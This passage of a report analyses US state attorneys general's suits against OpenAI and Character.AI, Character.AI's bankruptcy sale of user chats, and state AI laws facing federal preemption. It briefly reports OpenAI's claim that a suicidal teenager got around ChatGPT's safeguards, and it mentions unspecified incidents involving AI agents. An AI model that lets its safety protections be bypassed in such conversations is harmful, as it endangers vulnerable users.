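The teen version matters more because all the incidents in the October suits may date from before its release, so OpenAI can argue that a court has nothing left to fix. The states could still seek penalties for past violations, and they say it is far from clear that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company had a safe product for teenagers.

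### Free speech, Section 230 and causation

As of early December 2026, no court had decided any of these state suits. The closest ruling comes from a private suit that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the words were speech, and let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The parties later settled, and the court dismissed the case in October 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

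The free speech defense is weakest against the deception claims, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. It is stronger against an order limiting what a chatbot may say. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, so protecting children does not automatically justify restricting speech. An order to test models or verify ages would be easier to defend than one that banned certain topics.

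**Section 230** of a 1996 federal law protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It helps a search engine that links to a nudify site. It fits ChatGPT poorly because ChatGPT writes its own answers, although OpenAI could argue that those answers draw on users' prompts and other people's writing. Character.AI has a slightly better argument because its users write the descriptions of many characters. But the law does not protect a company that helped create the harmful material, and Character.AI's model writes what the characters say.

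A 2024 ruling in the states' case against Meta suggests how a court might divide the claims. The judge held that Section 230 blocked some of the claims that features such as endless scrolling were unfair, but let the states argue that Meta had misled the public about safety. Chatbot companies have a weaker case for immunity than Meta did, because Meta mostly showed people what other users had posted.

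Causation may be the most difficult issue for the states. A suicide usually has several causes, and a chatbot may have talked to someone who was already in crisis. In the California teenager's case, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. The states do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death to show that a safety claim was misleading, but for the unfairness claims they generally need evidence that its design caused substantial injury or was likely to cause it. OpenAI's records could settle much of this if they show how often dangerous conversations happen and whether changes to the model reduce them.

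### The Meta settlement

The states' settlement with Meta is their best reason to expect a large result. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims from nearly every state. The states had accused Meta, as they now accuse OpenAI, of designing a product that harmed children while telling the public it was safe.

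That settlement came almost three years after the main lawsuits, and the states had Meta's internal research on teenagers as evidence. They have not yet shown that they have comparable evidence about ChatGPT. More states may also need to join, since 10 states suing OpenAI over its users have much less leverage than nearly all the states had against Meta.

Meta's promises did not bind its competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. OpenAI makes a similar argument before any settlement, calling for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company." The argument is reasonable, since teenagers can move to another chatbot if one becomes stricter. But AGs can sue companies only over their own conduct, so lawmakers would have to make a rule for the whole industry.

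### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A settlement like Meta's also depends on the company being able to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually keep enforcing its consumer protection law. Kentucky could still win a court order, but it would have to seek any penalty through the bankruptcy, alongside the company's other creditors.

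The AGs were mainly concerned about what would happen to users' conversations. Two days after the filing, AGs from 39 states and the District of Columbia, with bankruptcy lawyers from NAAG, told the court that any sale had to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Jones quotes an example from their notice in which a chatbot posing as a therapist told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

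The AGs first objected to the auction rules, but Judge Brendan Shannon said on October 30 that he would overrule their objections, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. They did better on a **consumer privacy ombudsman**, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on selling personal data. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, had asked for one, and 39 states and the District of Columbia supported the request. Character.AI replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

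Shannon first encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, then later ordered the appointment. The US Trustee named Lucy Thomson on November 18. By then the company had chosen Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old entity that offered $10 million, as the lead bidder for its app and user data.

In late November, 42 AGs objected to the proposed sale of chat histories from more than 21 million US Character.AI accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. Some of the chats are about self-harm, eating disorders or sex, and the company links them to profiles, IP addresses and its own risk scores. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the data. Character.AI had told users in that policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," according to the Illinois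 Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

The AGs asked Shannon to reject the bidder, to exclude children's chats, other sensitive data and any models trained on that data, and to attach conditions to protect everyone else. The FTC has won similar remedies. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built with data the company had improperly collected from children.

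Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee and the ombudsman then dropped their objections to the bidder, but the AGs still opposed the sale.

On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won a $20 million license to some of the technology, but not to users' chats. Together the bids equal about six months of Character.AI's losses, so the states are unlikely to collect much in penalties.

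The announcement also said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company insisted that it was not selling to a data buyer and said that adults' information would move with the app so that they could keep using their accounts. Excluding minors' data gives the AGs much of what they wanted for children, and their objections probably helped. But *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2.1 million figure counts only accounts whose users said they were under 18. Children who lied about their age could still have their chats transferred, and removing chats does not undo the models' training on them.

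As of December 5, Shannon had not ruled on the sale, which he is due to consider at a hearing on December 7 and 8. For the adults whose chats are included, the main question is whether he will require the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises. The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but a condition in the court's order would be much easier for the states to enforce than that assurance.

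## State AI laws and the dispute over federal preemption

The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI rest mainly on general laws, which an AG usually can't use until a company has misled or endangered someone. Since 2024, several states have also passed laws specifically about AI. These laws set requirements that apply before any harm occurs, and the AG is responsible for enforcing them. They are the laws most at risk from federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

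### Four laws that AGs enforce

| Law | Main duties | AG's powers | Chance to cure | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Do not build or use AI intending to incite self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or make child sexual abuse material | Investigates and sues | 60 days | $200,000 per violation that cannot be cured | January 1, 2026 |
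| Colorado AI Act, as replaced in 2026 | Tell people when AI influences important decisions about them, explain bad outcomes and offer human review | Writes the rules; only the AG can enforce them | 60 days, until 2030 | $20,000 per violation in most cases | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Sues for penalties | None | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
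| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents | Sues for penalties | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |

The Texas law depends heavily on intent. If a hiring tool rejects more applicants of one race, that result alone does not prove a violation. The law reserves its largest penalty for violations a company cannot fix and caps the penalty for fixable ones at $12,000.

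California and New York regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. In both states the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought the state's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53, so a company can reuse much of its paperwork. But a developer generally has 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

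Nobody can enforce the Colorado and New York laws until January. The other two laws have been in force for most of a year, but no court is known to have ruled on a violation of either. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so it looks relevant to the Hugging Face attack. The first page of California's complaint does not cite it, however. SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times that of the Unfair Competition Law.

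### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's original act, signed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using an AI system. Legislators first moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. xAI sued in April, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's AG, Phil Weiser, and xAI jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, which it did on April 27, according to the National Law Review.

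The legislature replaced the 2024 act within weeks, before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14.

The new law focuses on disclosure. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant partly because of a score from a screening program. The landlord must have given notice that the program would be used, and must explain its role in the decision within 30 days of the rejection. The tenant can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though the landlord must offer that review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable." Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older civil rights law, but companies no longer have a separate duty to look for and prevent it in their AI systems.

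Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work will take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That would not pay for many investigations. The office does not have to give a company a chance to fix a violation that was knowing or repeated. Starting in 2028, it must report each year on the cases it brings.

Weiser has until January 1 to adopt the detailed rules. His office filed a draft in August and took comments until October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules will also cover a new chatbot law, which requires operators to estimate users' ages and send the AG an annual report.

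Businesses wanted more time, and Weiser's office answered that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind the office later, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to comply, but its point about the promise is fair. Weiser leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to keep that promise.

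### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can state in a statute that it displaces state rules. A court can also find that a statute does so by implication if a company could not obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or if federal rules are so complete that they leave the states no room to regulate. Courts usually want clear evidence before they reach that conclusion in areas the states have long regulated, such as consumer protection. Because there is no general federal AI statute, there is little federal law for a state AI law to conflict with.

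An executive order is an instruction to federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made this point about President Trump's order on state AI laws, writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the fight that followed. A president who wants to weaken state laws without Congress has to work indirectly:

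- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.
- **Funding.** The government can attach conditions to grants if Congress has authorized them. The conditions must be clear and related to the grant's purpose, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that they cannot amount to coercion.
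- **Agencies.** A federal agency can override state law only if Congress gave it the power to make rules on the subject.

Opponents of state AI laws often argue that the Constitution reserves interstate commerce for Congress. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The ruling suggests that a state can regulate AI products sold to its residents even if the developer has to change them everywhere. A state law that favored local companies over outsiders would be much easier to challenge in court.

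### From a state role to a fight over a moratorium

The AGs were initially open to federal rules. In June 2023, a group of 23, led by Colorado, Connecticut, Tennessee and Virginia, answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications. They supported independent standards for testing and auditing AI systems, with more scrutiny for riskier uses. They also asked that any federal law let state AGs enforce it alongside federal officials.

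In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. On May 16, 40 attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee and Utah, urged Congress to drop it. The moratorium exempted laws that treat AI like any other product, so many consumer protection cases might have survived, but companies could have argued in each case that the moratorium applied.

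The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it. Senators then tried to tie the moratorium to federal broadband money and shorten it to five years. When that compromise failed, the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. The AGs had helped show that the moratorium had opponents in both parties, but Republican governors and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had withdrawn from the compromise, probably had more influence on the final vote.

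The idea returned in November, when Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. This time 36 AGs signed a letter to Congress. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, they listed laws a moratorium could block, including ones on deepfakes, rent-setting software and spam calls. They also pointed out that most of the 20 states with broad privacy laws let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions. The leaders left preemption out of the defense bill, and the president turned to an executive order.

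### The executive order in practice

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the FTC to look for ways to override state rules. That month, 23 AGs told the FCC that it had no authority to preempt state AI laws.

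The Justice Department's first intervention appears to have been in xAI's suit against Colorado, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported the department's argument that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing developers to treat people differently by race or sex to avoid unequal results. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's further claims that the law compelled speech, was too vague and regulated companies outside the state.

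No judge ruled on their claims, because the new law removed most of what they were challenging. The administration can still count this as a qualified success, since Colorado had struggled for two years to agree on changes and then weakened the law within five weeks of being sued. But industry had been pressing for the same result since 2024, so the lawsuit was only part of the reason.

The department did worse in Minnesota, which had banned companies from providing "nudification" tools. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department supported xAI's request to suspend the law. Judge Donovan Frank refused the request in September. He wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images these tools produce, and he called the law "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (Klasfeld,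 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). Minnesota can fine companies while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and states can more easily defend laws on sexual images of real people than laws on hiring software, but it shows that federal support for a challenge is not enough to stop a state law.

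The FTC has tried a different theory. It argues that the federal ban on deceptive practices applies to AI, so a state cannot make a developer change a model's accurate answers into misleading ones. On July 1 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. By then, Colorado had repealed the provisions the proposal singled out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Like an AG's advisory, a policy statement does not bind a court, so the FTC's theory matters mainly as an argument companies can use when a state sues them.

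### The 2026 bills

Only Congress can settle the dispute for the whole country. In March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard." On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

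In return, the 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

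Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is more specific. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, protections for minors, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. AGs could therefore continue the ChatGPT suits and most work under Colorado's law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be much more likely to be preempted, because both center on risk transparency and incident reporting. Courts might have to decide whether "new" obligations include ones that states imposed before the bill passed.

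Trahan has since proposed a gentler approach, "floor preemption," in a summary published on November 19. A federal rule would replace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place. For example, a federal seven-day deadline for developers to report incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. Deciding which rule is more protective would be harder in other cases, such as when a state requires fewer but more detailed reports.

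The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House, which makes a broad moratorium unlikely to pass there. A new law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so a compromise may have to include some preemption.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that AI developers sell the same model in every state, so they would have to pay lawyers to comply with 50 sets of rules for one product. Large companies can afford that, but a start-up may have to delay a product or avoid some states. Supporters also argue that the strictest big state could end up setting policy for people who can't vote there. The administration adds that the burden of complying with so many laws would slow American companies in their competition with China.

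State rules do conflict. California and Colorado will both begin applying rules on automated decisions on January 1, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) identifies large differences between them. California's rules cover systems that substantially replace a human decision, while Colorado's law covers systems that materially influence a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. A bank whose loan officers properly review an AI score alongside other evidence could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's rules. Small firms particularly object that Colorado's law has no exemption based on size. A company can fall outside California's rules if it has less than about $28 million in revenue and does not handle or sell much personal data.

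The AGs reply that Congress has repeatedly proposed to remove state protections without replacing them with equivalent ones. States can also respond faster to a new harm, and Congress can learn from their experience which rules work. The argument about cost is weaker for frontier models than for hiring or lending software, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are similar and start-ups are mostly exempt from their main duties. The China argument is hard to test. Publishing a safety framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue little, but a state-imposed delay in releasing a model could cost it far more.

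There is still a good case for national rules on how companies develop the most powerful models. An accident during testing can damage computers in every state, and few AG offices have experts who could judge a developer's safety tests. A federal minimum that states could exceed would meet much of this need, but it would not satisfy companies that want a single set of rules.

### The September 2026 letter

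Twenty-six attorneys general asked Congress on September 24, 2026, to regulate AI development immediately. They cited the Hugging Face attack and incidents involving Anthropic's and Meta's agents. Their letter went to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

The AGs wanted experts to oversee federal safety testing and the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings. They asked for developers to have safety leaders who could make decisions without regard to profit. They also called for international cooperation to "pace AI advancement" and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They insisted that Congress not preempt state AI laws and that state officials have full authority to enforce federal AI laws, according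 to the Illinois Attorney General. That authority goes further than the shared enforcement AGs asked NTIA for in 2023.

In the letter, the attorneys general acknowledged that state lawsuits have limits. They wrote that they were using existing state laws against AI labs but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters," according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026), whose headline undercounts the states by one. They are right that some of what they want is beyond their power, since a state can sue a developer in its own courts but cannot negotiate with China over the pace of AI development.

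The September letter attracted far less Republican support than the letters against a moratorium. Its signers were all 24 Democratic AGs (from 23 states and the District of Columbia), American Samoa's AG, and one state Republican, Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond. Eleven Republican state AGs signed the November 2025 letter, but none of their offices signed in September. Twenty-three offices signed both letters, while Colorado, Oklahoma and Virginia had not signed in November. Forty AGs had signed the May 2025 letter.

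The two 2025 letters asked Congress to leave state laws alone, which a Republican who distrusts the federal government could easily support. The September letter called for a large new federal role and slower AI development, less than six weeks before an election and despite the president's preference for light regulation. Those demands may explain the missing signatures better than any loss of interest in suing AI companies. The Republican AGs of Idaho and Kansas signed the November 2025 letter but not the September one, and both sued OpenAI three weeks after the September letter.
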